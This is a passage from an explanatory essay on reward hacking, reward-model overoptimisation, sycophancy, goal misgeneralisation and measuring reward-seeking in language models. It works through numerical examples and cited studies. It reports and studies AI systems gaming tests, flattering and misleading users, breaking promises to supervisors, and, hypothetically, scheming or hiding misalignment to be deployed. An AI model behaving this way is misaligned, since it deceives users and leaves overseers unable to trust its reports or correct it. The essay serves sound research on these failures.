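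The standard deviation of the signal is $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41. The highest of 100 normal values lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning signal averages about 3.5. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much quality to expect behind a given signal. With both means at zero it is

$$\mathbb{E}[\,Q \mid S = s\,] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{\mathrm{Var}(Q) + \mathrm{Var}(E)}$$

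Quality and error each have a variance of 1, so each contributes half of the signal's variance. The winning fix has an average quality of about 1.8.

| Fixes to choose from | Signal of the winner | Quality of the winner | Quality if we could choose by quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

Anyone who treated the winning signal as the winner's true value would overrate the winner, and would overrate it more the more fixes she had compared. *Embedded Agency* suggests that this is the easiest kind of Goodhart's law to overcome, because Bayes' rule corrects for it. Someone who knows the two variances can halve every signal. This removes the bias from her estimate but leaves the signals in the same order, so she still picks the same fix.

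The example also shows a limit to Goodhart's law. Quality keeps rising as the search gets wider, so selecting by the signal still helps. A noisier grader would make selection less useful but not harmful. If the error had a standard deviation of 3, the best of 100 would score 7.9 on the signal and 0.8 on quality.

### When a few errors are enormous

This reassuring result depends on how common very large errors are. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as the values get larger. The normal distribution is light-tailed because extreme values become rare very quickly.

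If quality is distributed as before but the chance that an error exceeds $x$ is $1/x^2$ for any $x$ above 1, average quality is about 0.5 among fixes with a signal above 5, 0.2 above 10, and 0.02 above 100. With normal errors, a signal of 10 would have meant an average quality of 5. With these larger errors, a huge signal almost always belongs to an ordinary fix with a huge error, since an error above 100 occurs once in ten thousand fixes and a quality above 6 once in a billion. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) similarly finds that, for sums of this kind, normal errors give only a weak Goodhart's law, while errors with a thicker power-law tail than the goal's can make the measure and the goal negatively correlated among the top scores.

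Errors like these can't occur when the reward is the share of tests passed, because that share never exceeds 1. They could occur when the reward is how many times faster the program runs, if the assistant found a way to make the timer show a time near zero.

Developers often count on the penalty for moving away from the starting model to keep a flawed reward from doing damage. That penalty is usually the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL, which compares the trained policy $\pi$ with the starting policy $\pi_0$:

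$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_x \pi(x) \log \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this penalty can fail completely when errors are heavy-tailed. For any reward target and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit by producing the most extreme outputs slightly more often. With the errors above, one output in a million has an error over 1,000. A policy that produces such outputs 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the original model, gains about 20 in average reward at a KL of roughly 0.08, compared with 3.6 for choosing the best of 100 samples. Because 99% of its outputs are unchanged, the policy is hardly more useful than the original model.

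Kwa and colleagues prove the opposite for errors that are light-tailed and independent of quality. If quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty lets the best policy reach arbitrarily high quality.

They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, scoring 30,000 random strings of tokens and 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The rewards looked roughly normal, apart from one ambiguous case. This suggests light-tailed errors, though nobody can search every possible text for an extreme reward.

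The good result can disappear even with light-tailed errors if the errors depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues describe a signal that is exact for very good and very bad answers but has normally distributed errors, with a standard deviation of 2, for mediocre ones. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Yet a signal of 8 nearly always comes from a mediocre answer with a large positive error, because answers with a true quality of 8 are much rarer than mediocre answers with errors that large. The researchers suspect that the errors of real reward models also depend somewhat on quality, since answers get worse under heavy optimisation even though the rewards look light-tailed.

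### Proxies that cannot mislead

Developers might hope to avoid all this by choosing a proxy for which any gain in reward is at least harmless. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when such a proxy exists. They call two reward functions *hackable* if some pair of policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ gets opposite verdicts from them:

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

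A proxy reward and a true reward are *unhackable* if moving to a policy with a higher proxy reward never lowers the true reward. Their theorem covers environments with finitely many situations and actions. Over the set of all policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order, which makes the proxy as good as the true reward, or if one of them gives every policy the same total, which makes it useless for choosing between policies.

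Their example of a cleaning robot shows why the condition is so strict. The robot's owner wants the attic, bedroom and kitchen cleaned and cares equally about all three, but the proxy rewards only the attic and bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this proxy is unhackable, because leaving out the kitchen can create ties between policies but can't reverse their ranking. If the robot can clean each room with some probability, the proxy can rank a worse policy higher. A policy that always cleans the attic and nothing else gets a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. A policy that cleans the attic 90% of the time and always cleans the kitchen gets a lower proxy reward, 0.9, but a higher true reward, 1.9.

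The general reason is that a policy's total reward is the sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, weighted by the reward for that action. A policy that chooses actions with probabilities can take one action slightly less often and another much more often. Unless the two reward functions weight these differences in the same proportions, some such change raises one total and lowers the other. Language models choose their words with probabilities, so a reward that ignores the closing report has the same weakness. Under that reward, an assistant that passes 95% of the time and always lies scores higher than one that passes 94% of the time and always tells the truth.

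Considering only policies that already do well on the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic, doesn't rule out hacking, because both sets still allow small trades that raise the proxy and lower the true reward. Hacking can be avoided if the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues prove that if at least two policies in such a set behave differently, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. A company choosing among five finished versions of its assistant could therefore have a simplified score that never ranks a worse version above a better one. But the theorem proves only that such a score exists, and the company would need to know how good the five versions really were to tell whether it had found one. The guarantee also wouldn't cover a sixth version added later.

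Unhackability may well be too strict a requirement, because a proxy fails it if the proxy and the true reward rank any two policies in opposite orders, even policies that no training run would ever find. Skalse and colleagues note that a dishwashing reward counts as hackable because some policy solves climate change and leaves the dishes dirty, which is no reason to worry about dishwashing robots. They say that a hackable reward is far from guaranteed to be hacked. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a less strict definition, which starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some base policy, such as typical human driving. Reward hacking occurs when optimising that proxy leads to less true reward than the base policy earned. By this definition, the best of 100 fixes is not a case of hacking, since its quality is 1.8 and the average fix has a quality of 0.

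### Rewarding a step towards the goal

Optimising a proxy that is nearly right can still produce the worst possible behaviour. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows this with an example that has three abstract states and two actions, "move" and "stay". We can picture the states as those of a coding assistant that waits for bug reports, runs diagnostics and delivers fixes. The reward is 0 for waiting, −1 for running diagnostics, which costs money, and a large $M$ for delivering a fix, after which the assistant has to wait again. Each time it tries to move on from waiting, it succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$.

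With $M = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, an assistant that always moves on waits 100 steps on average, runs diagnostics once and delivers one fix. It earns 99 over 102 steps, or 0.97 per step, and no policy does better. The worst policy starts the diagnostics and keeps running them, earning −1 at every step.

Now the reward gets slightly mixed up with *value*, meaning how much reward a state leads to later. A state in which diagnostics are running has a high value, because a fix is one step away. If $r$ is the true reward, $V$ the value and $\beta$ the degree of confusion, the mistaken reward is

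$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V$$

| State | True reward | Value, compared with waiting | Mistaken reward at $\beta = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a bug report | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Running diagnostics | −1 | 97.1 | 3.9 |
| Delivering a fix | 100 | 99.0 | 99.95 |

Delivering a fix still has by far the highest reward, but the assistant can do it only about once in a hundred steps, while it can run diagnostics at every step. Running diagnostics forever earns 3.9 per step, and the full cycle earns (3.9 + 99.95)/102, or about 1.0. The policy that is best by the mistaken reward is therefore the worst by the true one. With these numbers, a confusion of just over 2% is enough to cause this reversal.

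People's choices can cause this confusion. In an example from the paper, Alice picks vegetables over ice cream, but her choice doesn't show whether she enjoys vegetables or dislikes them and cares about her health. Likewise, a rater who sees two unfinished attempts to fix a bug will prefer the one that looks more likely to succeed, while the usual training method assumes that she is comparing only the rewards earned so far. Marklund and colleagues prove that if raters compare single steps and also take future reward into account, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals the value, apart from a constant, so collecting more ratings would not correct the mistake.

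They grant that real learned rewards are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value, and that the theorem about slight confusion covers only their example. In other cases, they expect trouble where the real goal is hard to reach often but some step towards it is easy to repeat.

### What a reward model learns

A reward model learns to predict raters' choices, so it also learns their oversights, their guesses about the future and any surface feature that tends to go with a chosen answer. In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra describe a chat version of Meta's language model Llama 2 that refused to explain how to "kill" a process on a Linux computer. They argue that reward models score some phrases that don't help users, such as safety warnings, too highly, and that training then leads the language model to use them more.

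Measuring how much damage this does would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they defined as the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used the labels to train smaller proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

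The proxy's score kept climbing, while the gold score climbed and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL from the starting model, two formulas fit the gold score $R$:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and on the proxy. In the formula for choosing the best of $n$ answers, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first and $\beta$ sets how soon it starts to fall. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.2, the peak would be a gold score of 1.25, reached by choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. The best of 60,000 would score 1.16, slightly less than the 1.18 for the best of 100. The researchers chose the real formula using data on up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for 60,000 answers.

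The earlier formula for $\mathbb{E}[Q \mid S]$ can't produce this fall, because more selection never does harm when the errors are independent and normal. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the downturn mainly to the extremal kind of Goodhart's law. As optimisation continues, the answers become less like those the reward model was trained on, and its scores become unreliable. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, and more training data also helped. The KL penalty didn't produce better answers at a given distance from the starting model, and in this set-up it had much the same effect as stopping training earlier.

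Over-optimisation also occurs in some newer methods that train the language model directly on the pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the second formula fits these methods well, with GPT-4's verdicts used in place of the gold score. Correcting for length did not eliminate the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

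Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the peak depends on the number of comparisons $M$. In their theoretical model the gain $\Delta$ in true reward obeys

$$\Delta \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL budget, $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given request. Either quantity can be the bottleneck. If $K$ is small, there isn't enough optimisation to use what the comparisons reveal. If $M$ is small, further optimisation has nothing left to go on. The best of 100 samples has a KL of 3.6, which limits the gain to 2.7 standard deviations. Choosing by true quality, in the earlier table, gained 2.5.

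To test this, they had a 70-billion-parameter gold model label up to 300,000 pairs and trained proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. The peak gain grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of labelled pairs. For the smallest proxy with error-free labels, this explained 99% of the variation in peak gain, against 57% for a straight line, though a plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well. More ratings delay the point where optimisation stops helping, but the improvement is modest. If the gain were simply proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a 500-fold increase, would raise it by about 40%.

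In both sets of experiments, the standard is a reward model. Gao and colleagues point out that their curves leave out a second gap, between what raters choose and what they actually want. For example, a rater may pick an answer that only appears right. Over-optimisation relative to what raters want could therefore begin before these curves turn down.

### Why accuracy on pairs says little

Developers usually judge a reward model by its *accuracy*, the share of new answer pairs in which it scores the rater's choice higher. Lambert and Calandra report that accuracy tends to reach at most 60–75%. They add that developers assume a model's score from the reward model is linked to its quality in use, though nobody has proved this.

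The best-of-100 example shows how little we can conclude from an accuracy figure. A signal made of equal parts quality and error correctly ranks a random pair of fixes exactly 75% of the time. Choosing the best of 1,000 fixes by that signal gives an average quality of about 2.3, which is very good.

A second reward model might have a single blind spot. It gives its top score to fixes that copy the expected test results into the program, which make up one in a thousand, and it ranks all pairs without such a fix correctly. Only about 0.2% of random pairs contain one, so the model's accuracy is at least 99.8%. But if the user gets the highest-scoring of 1,000 fixes, there is a 63% chance that it is one of these. The second reward model is therefore far more accurate than the first but produces far worse results. Accuracy weights every pair equally, whereas optimisation selects the highest-scoring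 answers, so a few mistakes among those can determine what the user gets.

The accuracy figure also depends heavily on which pairs the developers test. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs in which both answers are good in general but only one suits the particular user. Human judges gave both answers similar marks for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, but around 4.9 against 1.5 out of 5 for fit with the user's wishes. The best reward model tested got 75.94% of pairs right in its best subject area. Ma and colleagues also report that results on their pairs predict the quality of the final answers better than earlier tests of personalisation do. Accuracy can therefore be informative, and it is more so when the test pairs differ in the respect that matters to the people who will use the model.

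### Approval as a target

The gap between what raters choose and what they want is well studied as *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell people what they would like to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues asked assistants factual questions and then challenged the answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of the questions. In a large set of human comparisons, agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer raters chose. The researchers also found that when a user held a misconception, the reward model used for Claude 2 scored a sycophantic answer above a plain truthful one 95% of the time.

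When Sharma and colleagues optimised against that reward model, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased, so training on approval doesn't necessarily make models more sycophantic. Raters also like true answers, and an answer that agrees with the user is often true because users are often right. This is the causal kind of Goodhart's law. An assistant that answers well will agree with a user who is right, but an assistant can also agree with a user who is wrong.

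Myra Cheng and colleagues found in 2025 that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, including when users described deceiving or harming someone. In their experiments, participants who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers as better and were more inclined to use it again.

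OpenAI had this problem with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same signal that our user gives her coding assistant. In late April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it within days because the model had become strikingly flattering. It endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI first explained that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, it said that the update had added a reward based on users' ratings. It believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

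OpenAI's standard tests had looked good before the release, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update on the basis of the test and trial results. It later called this the wrong decision. This is OpenAI's own account, and outsiders can't check how much the thumbs-up reward contributed compared with the other changes. Still, the trial users' approval was unlikely to reveal the fault, because flattery was part of what they approved of.

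In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested whether training on human approval makes mistakes harder to find. They trained models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs, and gave people between three and ten minutes to judge each answer. Training made the answers more convincing but no more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as right rose by 24.1 percentage points for the questions and 18.3 for the programs. The trained models defended wrong answers with invented or selective evidence, and wrote programs that were harder to read and tended to pass the simple tests a hurried person would try.

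Approval then becomes weaker evidence that a program is right, just as a passed test does when a model learns to write wrong fixes that pass. Suppose half the programs are right both before and after training, and people always accept 90% of the right ones. If the share of wrong ones they accept rises from 30% to 48%, the overall approval rate rises from 60% to 69%, but the chance that an accepted program is right falls from 75% to about 65%.

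The evaluators would probably have detected more with more time or better tools, so these numbers aren't an upper limit on what people can detect. But professional raters often work quickly, and the models in the experiment were small by later standards.

### When optimisation is safe

Defenders of training on rewards and ratings can answer that moderate optimisation usually helps, and the evidence so far supports them. When errors are normally distributed and independent, quality keeps rising as the search widens. In the results of Gao and colleagues, gold scores rise before they fall, so a signal that fails when used to pick the best of 60,000 candidates may still work for picking the best of 16. Skalse and colleagues observed in 2022 that developers who took some care had usually avoided reward hacking in practice.

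Developers cannot easily tell when to stop optimising. The proxy's score keeps rising after quality has peaked, so they need another measure, such as tests kept out of training, to notice the decline. They also cannot assume that a KL divergence that was safe for one method is safe for another, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-$n$ sampling for the same improvement. The decline can be sudden, as in experiments cited by Skalse and colleagues in which the true reward rose along with the proxy and then collapsed. What counts as moderate optimisation also depends on the system. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

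Developers can also limit what optimisation can gain, rather than how much of it they apply. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, propose splitting a goal into many requirements, each with a threshold beyond which further improvement adds nothing to the score. Without thresholds, a self-driving car that learns by imitating human drivers can raise its average score by predicting more exactly where people steer on a wide, empty road, even as it gets worse at avoiding rare hazards. With thresholds, better imitation can't make up for failing the requirement to avoid hazards. The method doesn't address requirements that developers didn't think to include.

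In one kind of task, any amount of optimisation is safe. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua observe that when the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem, the criterion for judging the system coincides with the outcome we want. A proof checker is a program that verifies each step of a formally written mathematical proof, and it is *sound* if it accepts only valid proofs. A system could search through a billion attempts, or deliberately look for strange ones, and whatever a sound checker accepted would still be a valid proof, so acceptance, like checkmate in chess, remains a criterion even when a system aims for it.

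Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua add that this doesn't make every reward in mathematical training perfectly aligned. Practical programs also rarely come with a precise statement of what they should do.

The invoicing program's developers could write such a statement, saying that every discounted total equals the price minus the discount, and reward the assistant only for code that comes with a machine-checked proof of this. Copying three expected totals into the program would then earn no reward. But if the statement left out the business's rule against applying two discounts to one order, the assistant could prove its program correct and still undercharge every customer who had two discounts.

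## What a system learns from being rewarded

Even a reward that matched the standard on every training task would not show what the system had learned. The reward, the standard and what guides the trained system's behavior are three different things. In the coding example, the reward goes to code that passes the tests, while the user needs correct totals and a true report. The assistant may be guided by what each customer owes, by what the tests check, or by some habit that happened to work on the training projects.

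### Whether reward has to be right

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *AGI Ruin* in 2022. It is a list of reasons to expect that very capable AI will kill everyone. Items 18 and 19 concern reward, and together they make this argument:

1. A reward signal depends on what sensors or raters pick up, so it isn't a reliable ground truth about whether the system did what people wanted.
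2. Some ways of producing a high signal are deadly, such as taking permanent control of whatever sends it.
3. A powerful enough system that strongly optimised for the signal would find those ways.
4. So the system would kill us even if training had aimed it at the signal perfectly.

Yudkowsky doesn't claim that such problems are impossible to solve. He thinks researchers are not on course to solve them in time.

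The alignment researcher Alex Turner replied in *Some of my disagreements with List of Lethalities*. He accepts the first step but denies that it matters much. He argues that we needn't look for a signal that would be safe to maximise, because trained systems don't generally maximise the signal they are trained on. In his words, reward "chisels cognition", meaning that it shapes how the system thinks.

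His example is a trainer teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs. At first she gives it a treat for lifting its front paws slightly off the ground. She doesn't value slightly lifted paws, but rewarding them is a step that reliably leads to a dog that stands up when told to, so the treat isn't a mistaken statement of her goal.

Yudkowsky and Turner both reject the constitutive view that success consists in high reward, but they disagree about what a system trained on reward will do. If Yudkowsky's third step describes real systems, every gap between the reward signal and the standard is dangerous. On Turner's view, a gap matters only if it strengthens the wrong habits. But his view also makes high reward weaker evidence of what a system has learned, because the same reward can strengthen different habits. A dog that lifts its paws for a treat may be learning to stand, to beg or to watch the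 trainer's hand.

### The case that reward is not the target

Turner set out the full argument in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, which argues that training on reward doesn't generally produce "reward optimizers". The essay defines a reward optimizer as a system that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. A person of this kind would rather have the pleasure of pizza without eating any than eat pizza without the pleasure.

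The argument starts from what the training algorithm does with the number. In the simplest version, called a policy gradient, one action $a$ in situation $s$ changes the network's parameters $w$ by

$$\Delta w = \eta\,(r - b)\,\nabla_w \log \pi_w(a \mid s)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $r$ is the reward and $b$ is the average reward. If a passing fix earns 1 and the average is 0.6, then $r - b$ is 0.4. The last factor is the direction in which the parameters have to move to make that action more probable. The reward determines only how far they move, and whether they move in that direction or the opposite one. The direction itself depends on how this particular network produced the action.

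Reward strengthens the routines that were active when the system acted. A robot rewarded for putting trash in a bin was presumably processing the trash, the bin and its own arm, so those routines become stronger. Considerations about reward become stronger only if they were already affecting what the robot did. Turner compares them with considerations about a blue wall. A robot that works in a blue room could in principle learn to put trash away because the wall will be blue afterwards, but nobody expects it to.

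One objection is that training selects for high reward, and so must produce systems that pursue it. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for everything that accompanies reward during training. If the robot gets a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red thing in the building, training equally favours reaching the goal, reaching red things and getting reward. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, yet most people don't spend their lives trying to leave as many as they can. Yudkowsky uses the same fact to argue that training won't instil the goal that developers select for. Turner thinks a better comparison is how each person's values develop from the brain's reward system, because that process is more like the training of an AI and has happened billions of times.

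A second objection is that some reinforcement learning algorithms provably reach the policy with the highest reward. The proofs assume that the system tries every action in every situation often enough. A person who learned this way would have to try every drug, and a robot would have to drive off every ledge. Real systems explore far less, so the proofs don't apply to them.

A capable system also wouldn't necessarily press its own reward button once it understood what the button did. Turner's robot can predict that pressing the button would strengthen its habit of pressing it, and that it would then put away less trash. If the robot has come to care about putting away trash, it has a reason not to press the button.

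The essay limits its claims to policy-gradient methods without planning. Turner expects the main lessons to carry over to other methods, but he allows that some of them could produce systems that optimize for reward, and that most learners will care about reward a little. A system that learns to predict reward and then searches for the plan with the highest prediction looks like a more serious exception, since the search itself optimizes for reward. Developers also choose among training methods by how much reward the resulting systems collect, so the whole process may select for reward more strongly than any single update does.

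The most important reply is that a language model, unlike the trash robot, which starts with no idea of reward, has read about reinforcement learning, unit tests and graders before anyone rewards it. While fixing the invoicing bug, it may produce the thought that the tests probably cover three discounts, and if the fix then passes, the update makes such thoughts more likely. Turner accepted this in a note added in 2025, writing that he hadn't understood this effect of training on text and that the question has to be settled by experiment.

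### Many rules fit the same examples

A reward record covers only the situations that came up in training. If twenty further situations could arise, with two possible actions in each, then $2^{20}$ policies, or about a million, behave identically in training and earn the same rewards. At most a few of them do what the developers want in all twenty.

The best-known discussion of this gap is in Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*. As Ginsborg recounts in *Wittgenstein on Going On*, a teacher trains a pupil to continue number series, and the pupil follows the order "+2" correctly up to 1000 but then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher protests, the pupil answers that he thought this was how he was meant to do it, or that he went on in the same way as before. Wittgenstein suggests that this pupil might naturally understand the order as we would understand "Add 2 up to 1000, 4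 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000".

Nothing in the pupil's earlier answers rules this out. The first 500 terms, 2 to 1000, fit the rule $f(n) = 2n$, but they also fit

$$f(n) = 2n + c\,(n-1)(n-2)\cdots(n-500)$$

for any number $c$, because the added product is zero for each of the first 500 terms. With $c = 0$ the next term is 1002. With $c = 2/500!$ it is 1004. Praise for 500 correct terms is equally deserved under both rules, so the praise can't show which one the pupil was following.

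In 1982 Saul Kripke turned the example into a sceptical argument about meaning. Suppose I have never added numbers as large as 57, and someone asks me for 68 + 57. I answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" I have always meant *quus*, which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise, so I ought to answer 5. All my past sums fit both meanings. If I cite an instruction I once gave myself, such as "count the two heaps together", the sceptic can reinterpret "count". I could reply that I was always disposed to say 125. Kripke objects that my dispositions include my mistakes, so they show what I will say, not what I ought to say. He concludes that no fact about me settles what I meant, and that we call someone's answer correct when it agrees with the community's.

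Many scholars think Kripke misread Wittgenstein, who also wrote that there is a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation. But the argument is useful here whichever reading is right, provided we are careful about how much of it we apply to trained networks. A network's parameters determine how probable each output is in each situation, so there is a fact about how the assistant would treat a fourth kind of discount, even if nobody has checked. The rewards don't determine that treatment, and neither the rewards nor the parameters determine whether it would be a mistake, which depends on the standard.

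Writing the rule down doesn't remove the difficulty. In *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, Badea and Artus (2021) argue that any rule given to a machine can be read in ways that fit its wording but that we would reject. They describe the "flying wedge" of early American football, in which a whole team linked arms in a V and charged down the pitch in front of the ball carrier. The play broke no rule, but it was dangerous and dull to watch. The game's authorities banned it because it defeated the point of a game of skill, although the rules never mentioned skill. An instruction such as "fix the bug, don't just pass the tests" narrows the range of rules an assistant might learn, but someone still has to judge what counts as fixing.

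### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal misgeneralisation* means that a system keeps its skills in new situations but uses them for something other than what its developers intended. In the classic experiment, Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained a system on a video game in which a character runs and jumps through obstacles to reach a coin. Collecting the coin earned the reward, and in training the coin was always at the far right of the level.

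The researchers then moved the coin elsewhere. The system still avoided the obstacles competently, but it often ran past the coin to the right-hand end. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in every training level, and the system had learned something closer to going right.

This reward came when the character touched the coin and at no other time, as the developers wanted. The system gained no reward by running past the coin, so the failure was not reward hacking. It shows that a system can fail to learn the standard even when the reward matches it perfectly throughout training.

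When the researchers placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels, the failure became much less common, because an agent that just went right then missed some of the reward. But they had to suspect that the agent was learning to go right before they could add levels to discourage it.

### Measuring whether a model goes by the grader

A language model could learn to aim at the grader's verdict itself, as the game system learned to go right. This is hard to detect, because a model that aims at the verdict and a model that aims at what the developers want will act alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader and watching whether its behaviour changed too.

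They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals. In one set of documents, the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and users prefer double ones. In the other set the preferences are reversed. The documents describe what graders and users like and never show a model acting on it, so the model can't simply copy the behaviour. If $R_1$ is the rate of single quotation marks in the first copy's code and $R_2$ the rate in the second's, the researchers measure

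$$\Delta = \log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive $\Delta$ means that the model sides with the grader.

The experiment depends on the grader and the users having opposing preferences. In early trials the documents described only one party's taste, and models guessed that everyone else shared it, so a model could adopt the grader's style to please users. The researchers also kept the preferences out of the prompt, because a model might disbelieve them or recognise that it was being tested and adjust its answers.

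To check the method, the researchers trained one version of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure correctly identified every time whom the version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, it failed for the version trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, as the original model already favoured the grader.

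They then applied the method to four stages of a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. The model's tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew from the early stages to the late ones. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between users and leadership, or between either of them and European law. This is evidence against the explanation that later versions were just better at absorbing the documents. The growth in siding with the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

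Another experiment was about honesty instead of coding style. The model promises a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then finds that it needs the tool to complete the task.

| Training stage | Breaks promise if grader rewards completion and leadership wants honesty | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty and leadership wants completion | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
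| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it read any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to lie. The 9% is striking because the late version mostly kept its word when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents described leaders who preferred a finished task. Its honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader rewarded. A second test, about falsified reports, showed a similar pattern.

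These results are limited evidence against Turner, partly because Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking more broadly than he does. They count a model as reward-seeking if its beliefs about the grader affect what it does, whether it values the grader's verdict for its own sake or as a means to something else. Also, a model that breaks its promise in order to finish a task does finish it, so it hasn't chosen reward over the task. The results on coding style are clearer evidence, because a program works equally well with either kind of quotation mark. They show that considerations about the grader can come to guide a language model, as Turner's later note allows, but not that reward has become its main aim.

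The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they regularly cheated. On one style choice, the original gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's taste by an average of 33 percentage points, and the version that cheated shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the figures were 2 and 15. The documents never mentioned the particular ways of cheating, so the models seem to have learned something more general than how to cheat in those ways.

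This evidence has limits. The growth over time appeared in a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. Training on the documents may have changed the models in ways that nobody checked, and where it had no effect, that could just mean the model hadn't learned what the documents said. But Højmark and colleagues report supporting evidence of a different kind. Anthropic found internal activity in Claude Fable 5 that represented the grader, and when its researchers suppressed that activity, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

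### Other aims that fit training equally well

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward is only one of several things a model might come to aim at for the same reasons. It calls a motivation "fit" if it leads to behaviour that training and selection preserve. A *fitness-seeker* aims to be preserved, or aims at something very close to that, such as reward. Two other kinds of system could be about as fit. One, the *schemer*, behaves well in training because that will help it pursue a separate aim later. The other has no single aim, only a collection of habits that together score well.

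Fitness-seekers also differ in which rewards they care about. One may care about the reward for a whole episode (all the actions that share a reward). Another may care only about the *return* on its present action, the discounted sum of the rewards from that action onwards.

When the only reward comes at the end of an episode and there is no discount, every action's return equals the episode's reward. If a coding assistant opens a file, edits it and passes the tests for a reward of 1, all three actions have a return of 1. The two aims then lead to the same behaviour, so such training cannot favour one over the other.

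A different way of rewarding a system can separate the reward for a whole episode from the return on each action. MONA, the method described earlier in which an overseer rates each step before anyone sees the result, leaves later rewards out of that return. A system guided by the whole episode's reward might still write weak tests to get an easy pass later, while one guided by the return on each action would write the tests that the overseer rated higher, which is the behavior MONA reinforces.

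A third kind of fitness-seeker aims at influence: it tries to be the system the developers deploy, even if that means getting less reward. Developers could test for this by credibly offering a system control of its own reward in an isolated test. A system that cared about reward in that episode would accept, while one that aimed at deployment would refuse because accepting would reveal that it was misaligned.

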